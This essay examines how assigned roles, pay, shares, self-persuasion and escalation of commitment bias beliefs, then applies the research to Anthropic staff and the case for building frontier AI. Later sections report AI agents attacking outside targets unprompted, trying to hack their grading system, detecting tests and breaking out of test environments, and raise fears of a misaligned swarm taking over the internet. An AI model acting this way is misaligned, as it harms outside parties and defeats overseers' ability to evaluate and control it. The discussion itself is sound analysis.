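Engel and Glöckner also had students rate each kind of evidence twice, first in everyday stories with no crime and then after the case. For example, students judged how far to trust a witness who was 95 percent sure of having recognized someone, first bringing flowers to a colleague and later leaving the scene of a theft. Their ratings of evidence that helped their side hardly changed, but they rated the evidence against it lower after the case. This drop accounted for the whole effect of the role on their predictions, and their choice of which pages of the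 file to reread did not account for it.

Spamann found the same bias in future lawyers, who learn in law school that most legal questions have two sides. In six semesters of a course on company law, 391 students at two leading American law schools took part in a mock Supreme Court argument about insider trading. Most had only 15 to 30 minutes to read the materials and 10 minutes to argue. The students then predicted in an anonymous survey who would win. More than half of those who had argued for the government thought it would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who had argued against it. Students who had played judges fell in between. In two of the semesters, half of the students first read a reminder that they had been advocates and should now answer as neutral observers, but the reminder had no detectable effect.

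None of these students would gain anything if their side won, so this isn't quite motivated reasoning. Both papers favour the explanation that people faced with conflicting evidence build the most coherent story they can, then reinterpret the awkward facts to fit it. An assigned role only has to suggest which story to build. If this is right, people paid to argue for one side every day may come to believe its case even if the money doesn't tempt them to.

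Some findings suggest that people may be less biased at work than in the laboratory. In Engel and Glöckner's first experiment, students who took longer over their prediction showed no bias, although they may have been less biased to begin with. Earlier research also found that such reinterpretations fade once people have finished the task. But employees' work doesn't end after 20 minutes, and experience may not reduce their bias. In *Forming beliefs about adjudicated outcomes* (1995), only people in roles they had extensive experience of were too optimistic about how a dispute would end.

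### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Real professionals choose their jobs, which makes their beliefs harder to interpret. Practising lawyers, for instance, lean towards their own side when predicting the results of their cases. Spamann notes that this could be partly because lawyers choose which side to work for. A lawyer who takes only the cases they believe in would show the same pattern without changing their mind.

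When teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania negotiate over pay, each side points to nearby districts it considers comparable. Babcock and two colleagues surveyed both sides and found that they chose self-serving comparisons, and that this was associated with failed negotiations. Autor points out that the answers may have been strategic. A union official who names only the best-paying districts might believe they are the right comparison, or might be rehearsing a position for the next round of talks.

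How people spend their own money is a better guide to their beliefs than a survey. Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong studied the home purchases and sales of managers who sold mortgage securities before the 2008 crash. A manager who knew that the housing market was about to collapse would have had good reason to sell their home or put off buying one. Cheng and colleagues found little sign that these managers had done either. This is good evidence that most of them were not knowingly selling bad securities, since they took the same risk with their own homes. It doesn't show that their pay changed their beliefs, because people who were already optimistic about housing may have been more likely to enter the business. Well-paid people also buy houses for many reasons besides their view of the market.

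For drug trials, the evidence is about what researchers publish. Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical research, found that industry-sponsored trials reached conclusions favourable to the product more often than other trials did. A biased researcher could produce that result, but so could an impartial one whose sponsor publishes only the successful trials or compares the new drug with a weak alternative. Companies may also be good at choosing promising drugs to test. The difference in published conclusions therefore doesn't establish what the researchers themselves believed.

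### The argument over shares at Anthropic

Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length about the risks of AI, joined the company in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. Before joining, he wrote publicly that owning shares might make him less inclined to push for things that would hurt the company commercially. A reader asked why he would accept them at all, arguing that someone who might have to say a model is unsafe should not stand to lose a huge sum by saying so.

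Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real and distinguished two dangers. The shares could distort a person's judgement about what is safe. They could also tempt someone with sound judgement, because the best decision for a shareholder may not be the best one for the world. He thought this applied most to the company's leaders, who own the most shares and have the most say in decisions. He also thought refusing the shares would solve much of the problem, although a large cash salary can also make people reluctant to cause trouble.

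He decided to accept the shares for the time being. He wanted to be able to give money away, but he also wanted security, freedom to choose his next job and money to help his family, and he was open about giving weight to both. He planned to live so that he could leave Anthropic, or see its shares fall, without hardship. He might give the shares up later if his role or his view of the situation changed.

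This is a candid answer, and Carlsmith's plan to keep his expenses under control is sensible because it reduces what he would lose by speaking up. His plan to reconsider later is weaker. The bargaining experiments suggest that people judge best before they know which side they are on, and by the time he reconsiders he will have spent months or years as an employee and shareholder.

A colleague at Anthropic, who also owned shares, thought the worry was mostly misplaced. The colleague had argued inside the company for things that would cost it money, and could not remember thinking about the value of the shares at the time. The colleague added that someone really motivated by money would put more effort into reducing their tax bill. Friends, status, a secure job and the pleasure of being on the inside seemed to the colleague far more likely than money to distort a person's views. The colleague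 guessed that choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco had at least ten times as much effect as money on how people think about these questions.

Critics replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them, so not noticing the money's influence is poor evidence that it has none. The colleague accepted that outsiders had no reason to be convinced, but remained confident. Another critic argued that even honourable people rationalize when the facts are ambiguous. In AI, it may never be obvious that a particular decision puts human survival at stake, and a financial interest can do the most harm when the stakes are unclear.

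The colleague may well be right that the job matters more than the shares. Moore et al. found that working for someone changed private judgements but found no detectable effect from the method of payment, and Engel and Glöckner's students were biased even though they had no financial interest in either side. But the critics are right that introspection is a poor guide to bias. Buyers' agents acknowledged a bias equal to about 3 percent of the gap between their estimates and the professors', so someone in that position who sincerely reports almost no bias could still have a great deal.

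The shares may still be harmful even if something else is worse. One critic concluded that Anthropic's staff should refuse the shares and also plan how to deal with their colleagues' influence. Staff can at least give up the shares, but they can't do their jobs without being exposed to the influence of working there.

The colleague had made a legally binding pledge to give half of the shares to charity, and noted that other employees had pledged far more in total, often to similar causes. Someone who cares about those causes therefore has nearly as much reason to want Anthropic to succeed whether or not they own shares. The colleague meant this as a reason not to worry about one person's holding, but it also gives reason to worry about the whole company. According to another employee, Anthropic adds three dollars for every dollar of shares that some early staff give away, on up to half of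 their holding. A $1 million pledge would then send $4 million to charity, and a 10 percent fall in the share price would cost the charity $400,000 if the match is also in shares. Pledging shares removes the personal gain from them but leaves a moral reason to want their price to rise. In Cusimano and Lombrozo's studies, people were often comfortable letting moral reasons influence their beliefs.

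Owning shares does make a person's arguments for caution more believable inside the company, because someone who proposes an expensive delay can tell colleagues that they will all lose money together. But outsiders often can't tell what is in a company's interest, and many already think that warnings about extinction are good for sales, so they will find it easier to trust someone who owns no shares.

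### Comparing researchers by employer

The 2022 AI Impacts survey doesn't show whether working for an AI company changes people's estimates of the danger, because its figures combine people in companies with people in universities. Separating the two groups would help only a little, because their views may have differed before the company researchers were hired. Suppose company researchers put the risk at 6 percent on average and academics put it at 10 percent. If the company researchers had put it at 7 percent before they were hired, selection would explain three points of the four-point gap and the job would explain one at most, unless academics' views had changed too.

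Even the remaining point might come from unpublished test results that company researchers see, rather than from bias. The academics aren't neutral either, since many of them have research money from AI companies or hope to work for one. It also isn't clear which answer would suit the employer, since high estimates fit Anthropic's reputation for caution. Asking people whether their own employer should be building advanced AI would be a better test.

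Following the same people over time would be more informative than comparing two groups once. Anthropic's shares have traded on the Nasdaq since November 2026, so their price can move for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a fall in the whole market. If employees with large holdings became less worried about AI whenever the price rose, and colleagues in the same jobs with small holdings did not, money would be the obvious explanation.

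Half of such a comparison already exists for one person, Carlsmith. Before he owned any Anthropic shares, he published his main views on AI, including an estimate that it has at least a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity's future. He plans to stay in touch with people who disagree with the company, but has declined to promise that his opinions won't move closer to his colleagues', because he might learn something there that should change his mind. If they do move, it will be hard for anyone, including him, to tell how much of the change came from what he learned and how much from the influence of the people around him.

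## How acting and persuading change the persuader's own beliefs

Employees also have to speak for their organization. A recruiter tells candidates that the company is careful, and an executive tells investors that the plan will work. Psychologists have suspected since the 1950s that saying such things changes what the speaker believes, even if the speaker had doubts at first. They disagree about why, and the most famous explanation did poorly in a recent large test.

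### An hour of turning pegs

In 1957 the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed the theory of cognitive dissonance. According to the theory, people feel discomfort when their beliefs conflict or when they act against a belief, and may relieve it by changing a belief. For example, someone who has told a stranger that a boring job is fun can't take the words back, so they may decide that the job was fairly interesting.

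The theory makes an odd prediction about money. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, took the strength of the dissonance to depend on

D / (D + C),

where D is the weight of everything that conflicts with the statement and C is the weight of everything that justifies making it. To make up some numbers, suppose the speaker's real opinion gives a D of 6. If a small payment gives a C of 2, the ratio is 0.75. If a large payment gives a C of 6, it is 0.5. Someone who gets a lot of money for saying what they don't believe should therefore change their mind less than someone who gets barely enough to say it.

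Festinger and Carlsmith tried this on 71 male students at Stanford. Each student spent half an hour loading spools onto a tray and emptying it, then another half hour turning square pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then said the usual assistant was away, and offered some students $1 and others $20 to tell the next participant, who was really a student working for the experimenters, that the tasks were enjoyable. A control group didn't have to tell her anything. Finally, an interviewer who didn't know which group each student was in asked him to rate the tasks from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely interesting).

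The average rating was −0.45 in the control group, −0.05 among students who got $20 and +1.35 among those who got $1. Two raters went through recordings of the conversations and, if anything, found the $20 students slightly more persuasive. This is evidence against the explanation that the $1 students convinced themselves by trying harder to convince the woman.

The experiment was small, with 20 students in each group after the researchers dropped seven of the 27 in the $1 group and four of the 24 in the $20 group. They dropped some for being suspicious and others for refusing the job or telling the woman the truth. The students who refused to praise the tasks may well have been the ones who found them dullest. If so, leaving them out made the $1 group look keener on the tasks.

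The psychologist Daryl Bem offered a rival explanation in the 1960s that involves no discomfort. According to his self-perception theory, people often work out their own attitudes from their behavior and its circumstances, much as an onlooker would. An onlooker who hears a man praise a task for $20 will assume he did it for the money. If the man got only $1, the onlooker will probably conclude that he liked the task, and on Bem's account the man concludes the same about himself.

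### Thirty-nine laboratories

Later researchers mostly varied choice instead of payment. They asked students to write an essay in favour of a policy the students opposed, and reminded some that they were free to refuse. The usual version of dissonance theory predicts that students who felt free to refuse will change their minds more, because those who felt they had to write the essay have an excuse for it.

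Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this prediction in 39 laboratories across 19 countries, with 4,898 participants. They based their design on a 1983 experiment that had found a very large effect with ten people in each group. Nearly all the laboratories used a rise in the university's tuition fees as the unpopular policy. A comparison group wrote about other policies that a university committee might consider. The table gives averages on nine-point scales, after exclusions.

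| What students wrote | How free they felt to refuse | Support for the policy afterwards | Rise in support since an earlier survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments for the policy, with a reminder that they could refuse | 6.50 | 2.60 | 1.00 |
| Arguments for the policy, on instruction | 4.44 | 2.66 | 0.97 |
| Suggestions on other topics, with a reminder that they could refuse | 6.91 | 2.14 | 0.47 |

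The reminder made students feel freer but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. Writing in favour of the policy changed their attitudes by about half a point, although the students who did so were still firmly against it.

Critics pointed out that students who wrote on instruction still felt moderately free, so they may have felt dissonance too. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, replied that people in the low-choice groups of nine earlier studies had felt even freer, yet the researchers had interpreted those results as support for the theory. Most of the earlier experiments also had fewer than 25 people in each group. Sleegers and colleagues don't claim to have disproved dissonance theory, and they didn't retest the effect of payment. But after a failure on this scale, it would be unwise to rely on the prediction about choice.

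It is less clear why the essays had any effect. Students who argued for the policy felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than the comparison group, which Vaidis and colleagues count against Bem. But among the students who had the reminder and argued for the policy, those who felt worst ended up least in favour of it. Perhaps the students with the strongest objections both hated writing the essay and kept their original view. Either way, there is no good evidence that the discomfort caused the change. A simpler explanation is self-persuasion, coming to believe a position because one has had to argue for it. Someone who spends five minutes thinking of reasons for higher fees may find a few of them convincing.

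### Debaters who believe their side

Competitive debaters are good at persuading people and care a great deal about it, unlike students writing a single essay for a psychologist, who have little reason to. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. The organizers announce a motion, assign each team to a side at random and give everyone 15 minutes to prepare, with no research allowed.

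The researchers asked debaters about facts that would help one side. For a motion regretting free movement in the EU, for example, debaters estimated the chance that more than 35 percent of British people in a 2018 poll saw more disadvantages than advantages for Britain in the Schengen Area, Europe's passport-free zone. They also estimated how likely one side was to win most of the debates on the same motion in other rooms, which measured their confidence in the case rather than in their own speaking. Finally, they divided money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

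After 15 minutes of preparation, the two sides were already 7 percentage points apart on the facts and 6 points apart on which side would win elsewhere. The gap in donations was too small to distinguish from chance before the debate, but a small gap appeared afterwards. After an hour of listening to the other side, the debaters were still about 5 points apart on the facts and 8 points apart on who would win. They could list more opposing arguments than before, which shows they had been listening. The gap on the facts between left-leaning and right-leaning debaters shrank from 4.6 points to 1.4. So the debates did change people's minds, but apparently not about the side they had just defended.

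The researchers paid for accuracy, but as in the motorcycle experiments, people could shade their answers cheaply. A debater who gave a probability q won a prize with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the statement was true and 1 − q² if it was false. For a debater whose real belief is p, reporting q instead lowers the chance of winning by

(p − q)².

A debater who believes 50 percent but reports 57 percent lowers the chance of winning the prize by 0.07², or about half a percentage point. With a €50 prize, that is an expected loss of 25 cents, so it is not very surprising that raising the prize from €5 to €50 had no clear effect on the bias. The survey on the second day is better evidence that the debaters' beliefs were sincere. By then they had argued about other things and had little reason to keep defending an old position, but the gap in their factual beliefs was still 80 percent as large as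 it was right after the debates.

On average, the effects were only about a fifth as large as in comparable laboratory studies, perhaps because journals prefer striking results or because experimenters choose topics likely to produce them. The effects also varied a lot by motion. On hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, the gap in factual beliefs was more than three times the average, while some other motions showed no gap. More experienced debaters showed about half as much bias on the facts as less experienced ones, but just as much bias about which side had the stronger case. Judges at the online tournaments expected the bias, predicting a gap of 7.7 points in confidence when the actual gap was 7.2.

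Part of the cause was one-sided preparation, which debaters didn't fully allow for when they judged how strong their side was. They came up with almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and this imbalance accounted for 14 percent of the bias on the facts and 44 percent of the bias in confidence.

### Deceiving oneself to convince others

The debaters' bias might be useful to them, even though it looks like a mistake. In *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, von Hippel and Trivers (2011) argue that people evolved to deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. Liars can give themselves away, and keeping up a lie takes mental effort. A person who believes the false story avoids both problems.

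In *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019), Schwardmann and van der Weele tested whether people become more confident in their own performance when they expect to persuade others of it. They gave 288 people an intelligence test and told half of them that they could earn €15 by later convincing "employers", face to face, that they had done well. Everyone then privately estimated their chance of being in the top two of their group of four, and was paid for accuracy. The estimates averaged 62 percent among those who expected to persuade employers and 58 percent among the others. This difference loses statistical significance if one unusually modest person in the comparison group is excluded. But a second experiment with 400 people found a larger difference, 61 percent to 54 percent.

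The first experiment also tested whether confidence makes people more persuasive. The researchers gave the would-be persuaders feedback that was wrong a quarter of the time, so by luck some became more confident than others with equally good scores. Each extra point of private confidence raised the employers' estimate of a persuader by about a third of a point. At that rate, the extra confidence people got from expecting to persuade would raise the employers' estimate by one or two points. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) likewise found that people who expected to persuade others overestimated their own performance and looked for flattering feedback, and that the added confidence made them more persuasive.

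These experiments support the claim that self-deception can help a persuader, but they can't show that it evolved for that purpose. The psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think that people reason largely to persuade others, and that believing one's own arguments is a by-product. The debating results fit both accounts. Debaters who already agreed with their assigned side scored slightly better, but the evidence for this was weak.

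In *Protesting too much*, McKay, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec object that von Hippel and Trivers ignore the moral burden of deceiving people and whether listeners find self-deceived speech credible. They suggest that people sometimes affirm a belief as a signal to themselves, which would explain why some affirmations sound like a ritual and why self-deceivers often say more than they seem to believe. If so, an executive who recites the company's mission with feeling may believe it less than a listener would think. Other critics asked whether a self-deceiver must still hold the truth somewhere in mind. Von Hippel and Trivers took up this and nine other questions in *Reflections on self-deception* (2011).

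### A chief executive's thousandth pitch

Suppose the chief executive of a frontier AI company is privately 60 percent confident that the world is better off with the company competing to build advanced AI. The company needs money, so the executive works out why investors should provide it, then spends years making much the same case to recruits, regulators and staff.

The executive will almost certainly end up knowing more arguments for the company than against it. Debaters' lists of arguments became lopsided in 15 minutes, and an executive has every reason to keep collecting arguments for the company.

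Some change in private belief is also likely, though the evidence is less direct. Debaters don't choose their side, while the executive already leaned towards this one and so has less room to move. An executive who says what they think will feel little dissonance. Dissonance should arise when the pitch goes further than the belief, as when someone who is 60 percent confident tells investors that there is no doubt. Even then, both Festinger's theory and Bem's imply that a rich executive's beliefs are fairly safe from change, because a fortune in shares is an obvious reason to have made the claim. But if people are persuaded by the arguments they come up with, the fortune offers little protection, because the executive still has to think of those arguments.

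Beliefs that are hard to check will probably change the most. An executive who overestimates next quarter's sales will find out in three months, but may never learn whether a rival would have been less careful. Similarly, the experienced debaters were less biased about facts but no less biased about which side had the better case.

An hour of opposing arguments helped the debaters little, so tough questions from investors may not help executives much either. But investors can refuse to invest and regulators can impose rules, which gives an executive more reason than a debater to take an objection seriously.

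The greatest leap is from days to years. After a debate, each side was about 2.5 points from the midpoint between them on the facts, and about 80 percent of the gap remained the next day. If every pitch added 2.5 points and a fifth of the total wore off each day, an executive who pitched daily would level off at

2.5 / (1 − 0.8) = 12.5 points

above where they started. One who pitched weekly would level off at about 3 points. The sum is only an illustration, because nobody has measured whether the effect builds up like this. The hundredth pitch might add nothing, since it contains no new arguments. Or the belief might stop fading once the executive has built a career and a circle of friends around it. An executive may also defend the plan because they chose it and have sunk years into it, which would be hard to separate from the effect of pitching.

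Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that self-persuasion could explain why founders who talk up their start-ups to investors are overconfident, but they call this extrapolation speculative. They also cite research on financial advisers who invest their own money in the underperforming funds they earn commissions for selling. These advisers probably believe their own advice, but they may have believed it before they took the job, as may the mortgage managers who kept their homes before the 2008 crash.

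The same problem would arise with an AI executive whose public position had moved towards the company's interests. Their public statements are part of the pitch, so the move could be salesmanship rather than a change in belief. Comparing private estimates the executive made before the first investor meeting with later ones given to somebody they had no reason to persuade would provide better evidence.

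## Escalation of commitment and the case for staying at the frontier

An executive who has pitched a plan for years has usually also chosen it and spent a great deal on it, which may make it harder to drop if it goes badly. Psychologists use the term "escalation of commitment" for putting more into a failing course of action because one chose it or has already invested in it. It is an obvious thing to suspect at a company that has raised billions to build something its own staff think could kill everyone. But the experimental evidence for escalation is weaker than its reputation suggests, and continuing with a plan is sometimes right.

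### Two products and $20 million

In 1976 the psychologist Barry Staw asked people to imagine being the finance chief of a large company whose income was falling. The company had $10 million to spend on developing either its consumer products or its industrial products. Some people made the choice themselves and wrote a short justification. Others read that somebody else had made it. Everyone then saw five years of results. In half the cases the chosen products had kept losing money while the neglected ones had become profitable, and in the other half the reverse had happened. Finally, people divided another $20 million between the two however they liked.

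Staw needed all four groups because giving a struggling product more money is sometimes reasonable, since it may have struggled for lack of money. But that reasoning applies equally whoever made the earlier choice. Staw found that people gave far more to the failing products if they had chosen those products themselves, as described in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021).

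Staw explained escalation as self-justification. People keep spending because pulling out would mean admitting a mistake, and spending more might still prove them right. Other researchers attributed it to sunk costs, meaning money or time that people can't get back. People hate to waste what they have spent, so they spend more trying to recover it.

People may also take bigger risks when every option looks like a loss. Suppose a manager has lost $10 million on a project and can either close it or spend another $5 million for a 30 percent chance of getting all $15 million back. Continuing raises the expected loss slightly, to $10.5 million, but it is the only way to break even. A newcomer would see the same offer as paying $5 million for a 30 percent chance of $15 million, which is worth $4.5 million on average, and would probably decline.

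Finally, public identity can drive escalation. A leader who has told the world that a plan will work loses face by dropping it, so they may keep increasing spending on it months after they privately stopped believing in it.

### A mixed record

*Cleaning up the big muddy*, a 2012 meta-analysis by Sleesman, Conlon, McNamara and Miles, found that people tended to escalate their commitment more when they were responsible for the original decision and when they had already invested more in it. But pooling results can't correct for experiments that failed to find an effect and were never published.

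Białek and colleagues translated Staw's story into Polish and recruited 425 people. They dropped those who finished suspiciously quickly or slowly, which left 365, about 50 percent more than Staw had. Participants gave more money to whichever products were doing well. Who had chosen the products made no detectable difference, and neither did participants' skill with numbers or habit of reflection.

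The researchers did leave out one thing, the written justification, because they thought it made the comparison less clear. Yet the debating experiments suggest that arguing for a position is enough to shift a person's beliefs, so the researchers may have removed part of the cause. If so, some of what Staw observed was self-persuasion. Executives have to justify their decisions all the time. They also have careers at stake, while someone who has just picked "industrial products" on a screen has very little pride to protect.

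Two later replication attempts were somewhat more successful. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt ran two experiments in 2022, and the first found no evidence that the effect was stable over time. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists their outcome as mixed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for Staw from an experiment that was preregistered, meaning the researchers committed to their methods in advance.

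Research on sunk costs is just as uneven. Białek and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same people honoured sunk costs in imaginary scenarios but did the opposite when they had to act. Escalation probably happens in some conditions, but heavy spending alone is not enough reason to assume it of a particular executive.

Staw later studied real decisions at banks. When a borrower stops paying, executives have to decide when to admit that the money is gone, and those who approved the loan have a reason to wait. In *Escalation at the credit window* (1997), Staw, Barsade and Koput followed banks in California and found that they recognized and wrote off more bad loans after senior executives left. This fits self-justification better than sunk costs, because replacing the executives didn't change how much money the bank had already lost.

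But a new executive has interests too. One who declares large losses in the first year can blame the previous management, and later results will look better by comparison. Boards may also choose a successor because they want someone to clear out the bad loans. Changing leaders is a possible remedy for escalation, but a successor who judges the loans more harshly may be no more impartial than the predecessor.

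### When carrying on makes sense

Suppose a project needs another 60 to finish and has a 50 percent chance of yielding 100. From here its expected value is

0.5 × 100 − 60 = −10,

so the company should stop, whether it has already spent 5 or 5,000. Past spending matters only through what it leaves to be done. If earlier work had cut the remaining cost to 45, finishing would be worth 5 on average, but that would be equally true if the company had got the work for free.

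Carrying on might also buy something besides the 100, such as information or influence over other people. If the extra is worth more than 10, the company should continue. Information is the easier of the two to put a number on. Say the first 10 of the 60 pays for a test that will show for certain whether the project can succeed. The company pays the 10, and pays the other 50 only after good news:

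−10 + 0.5 × (100 − 50) = 15.

A losing project has become a good one. But the sum assumes that the company really does stop after bad news. If it carries on anyway with probability e, it throws away 50 each time it does so, and the plan is worth

15 − 25e.

This falls to zero when e is 0.6, so a company that would ignore bad news more than 60 percent of the time shouldn't pay for the test. Two teams with the same project can therefore be right to make different choices about whether to carry on and see, depending on how each would respond to bad news.

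Influence is harder to value, and the people estimating it usually want to continue. It is also the main benefit that a safety-focused AI company says it gets from staying at the frontier.

### The case for building it

Dario Amodei went into AI in 2014, hoping it would speed up medical research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he explains why he still thinks Anthropic should build AI despite the danger. He believes that how dangerous AI is depends on how people build it, and that a careful company can make the whole industry safer than it would be without that company.

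The argument for staying at the frontier has four premises. Powerful AI is coming whether or not Anthropic builds it. Other companies would be less careful. Doing good safety research and influencing the rest of the industry both require frontier models. Anthropic would stop if the risks of building came to outweigh the benefits.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) called humanity's passage to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". Evidence that progress depends on a few people's choices would count against that claim, and there is some evidence that it once did. According to the journalist Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, Amodei pushed while he was there to make GPT-3, its 2020 language model, as big as possible, using all ten thousand chips in a new supercomputer. Some colleagues favoured a more gradual approach. Hao also reports that Google's leaders didn't pool their resources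 for a rival until ChatGPT frightened them.

Critics conclude that Anthropic's founders helped start the race they now treat as unavoidable. That would be painful for anyone who had done the work to accept, so escalation of commitment is likely to distort their judgment here. But the criticism applies mostly to 2020. At least four large companies are now at the frontier, so one company's withdrawal would change much less than it would have then. If starting was a mistake, it is as irrelevant to today's decision as money already spent.

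A workable agreement to hold back would be better evidence today against the inevitability of powerful AI. Nolan reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a September statement in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped that voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace". These statements make a slower arrival look more feasible, though they hardly show that nobody will build powerful AI.

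The claim that rivals are less careful got some support in the summer of 2026. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face, without being asked to. They also tried to hack the system grading them. But Amodei acknowledged similar but less severe incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). OpenAI had also said in August that it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026).

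People at any company can easily believe they are the careful ones. If the staff of four companies each think their own is the most careful, at least three groups are wrong. The best evidence against Anthropic's version of this belief would be a ranking by outside inspectors who had seen inside several companies and placed it no higher than the others. Its founders might struggle to accept that ranking, because they left OpenAI partly over safety, and a careful OpenAI would make their departure look less necessary. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia of OpenAI", and of China, which helped to justify pushing ahead.

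Amodei argues that a safety-focused company needs frontier models to study the dangers of AI. He says the models of 2023 were too weak for anyone to learn much about those dangers from them, because they couldn't deceive people effectively or act coherently in the world, whereas current models can go wrong in ways worth studying. He also says Anthropic influences other companies through what he calls a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in a practice after a few candidates mention it.

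Amodei concedes that a leading company speeds up the whole field. He also says that the race to the top still works for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic's example makes rivals race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as well as towards better practices. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate. He also suspects that some job candidates praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which misleads rivals about how much recruits care about it.

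This premise would be less credible if rivals copied Anthropic's capabilities faster than its precautions, or if outside researchers with good access to other companies' models made equally useful discoveries. Anthropic has spent years and vast sums reaching the frontier, and that investment would make it very unwelcome to learn that second place, or a well-run laboratory with no products, would have worked nearly as well.

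Amodei thinks it is possible to build AI safely, and adds in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He names no test result or event that would change his mind. Anthropic has dropped its commitment to pause, so a stop now depends on a change of mind among the people who have invested the most in the belief that AI can be built safely.

Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz replies that it sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice and sometimes doesn't. The sacrifices, including the partial pause in releases in November, are evidence that Anthropic would respond to bad news. But each left the company in business at or near the frontier, so they are weaker evidence that it would give up its place there. Anthropic's leaders would provide clear evidence against the promise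 if they named a condition for stopping, saw it met and carried on, but that evidence can't appear if they never name one.

The argument depends on this promise more than its place at the end suggests. Even if powerful AI is coming, rivals are careless and frontier models are useful, a company that would never stop has an e of 1, which turns the gain of 15 in the example above into a loss of 10.

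### A resignation and two replies

Coxon, who was 27, announced his resignation on 8 September 2026. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. He had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares there would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He still owned shares in OpenAI, which he criticized just as publicly.

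He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but he worried about what would come next, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or skip steps in its oversight. He also said that models now routinely detect when someone is testing them, which makes them harder to monitor. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software blog, quotes his view that the remedy might include "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

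If escalation is at work, people with little invested should find it easiest to leave. Coxon had little invested in Anthropic, but he had spent three years helping to build such models. One resignation can't settle the question, and other researchers have quit over safety after much longer careers.

The replies from people who stayed were more unusual. Evan Hubinger, who had put the risk of extinction above 10 percent, added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning getting it to do what people intend, and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", Nolan reports. A few days later Amodei told CNN he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

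The belief that keeps people working at Anthropic, and keeps the company running, is "it is better that we build it". A person can hold this belief while being very frightened of the risks. An observer looking for convenient beliefs at an AI company would probably start with "the risk is small", but these people don't believe that.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe would be R if Anthropic didn't exist. Its safety work and influence remove s, and its contribution to the race adds a. The risk with Anthropic is then

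R − s + a,

and the world is better off with Anthropic if s is greater than a. The numbers below are invented.

| Risk without Anthropic | Removed by its safety work | Added by speeding up the race | Risk with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 4% | 2% | 10% |
| 12% | 4% | 6% | 14% |

Hubinger's estimate that the risk is at least 10 percent is frank and alarming, but it doesn't help anyone tell whether Anthropic is doing a great deal of good or making things worse. Someone could give the same estimate in either case.

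The evidence on the two beliefs also differs greatly. Staff at these companies keep seeing signs of danger, such as models breaking out of their test environments, so they would find it hard to keep believing that the risk is small. But nobody can measure s or a, and reasonable people can argue for almost any value of either, so wishful thinking can most easily influence these estimates.

Bad news can also strengthen commitment. In Staw's experiment, five years of losses were a reason to move the money elsewhere. But someone who already thinks that rivals are careless can take a frightening test result seriously, honestly raise their estimate of the danger, and see this as more reason to keep the careful company in front. They may even be right, if a careful company removes a fixed share of whatever risk there is. In that case, no amount of danger can count against the project by itself.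 Only evidence about s and a can, and a team that studies how dangerous its models are may never gather that evidence.

Outsiders, too, often miss the difference between believing that the technology is dangerous and believing that Anthropic should be the one to build it. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that after Coxon resigned, the investor Azeem Azhar said Anthropic's share prospectus would be the best test of whether it seriously believed in the risk. A warning in the prospectus would show that the company was willing to admit the danger to investors, but it wouldn't test the second belief. paddo got closer, arguing that Coxon and Amodei agreed about the danger and disagreed about who should be in control.

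### Nine hours in September

On 12 September, four days after the resignation, Amodei published his first essay on pacing the frontier, which called for companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of AI and that the OpenAI incident had shown what a misaligned swarm might do. He worried that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

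An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI competes with Anthropic and also sells it data centre capacity, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed early that afternoon. By evening Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had called the direction correct. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counted nine hours from the first statement to the last.

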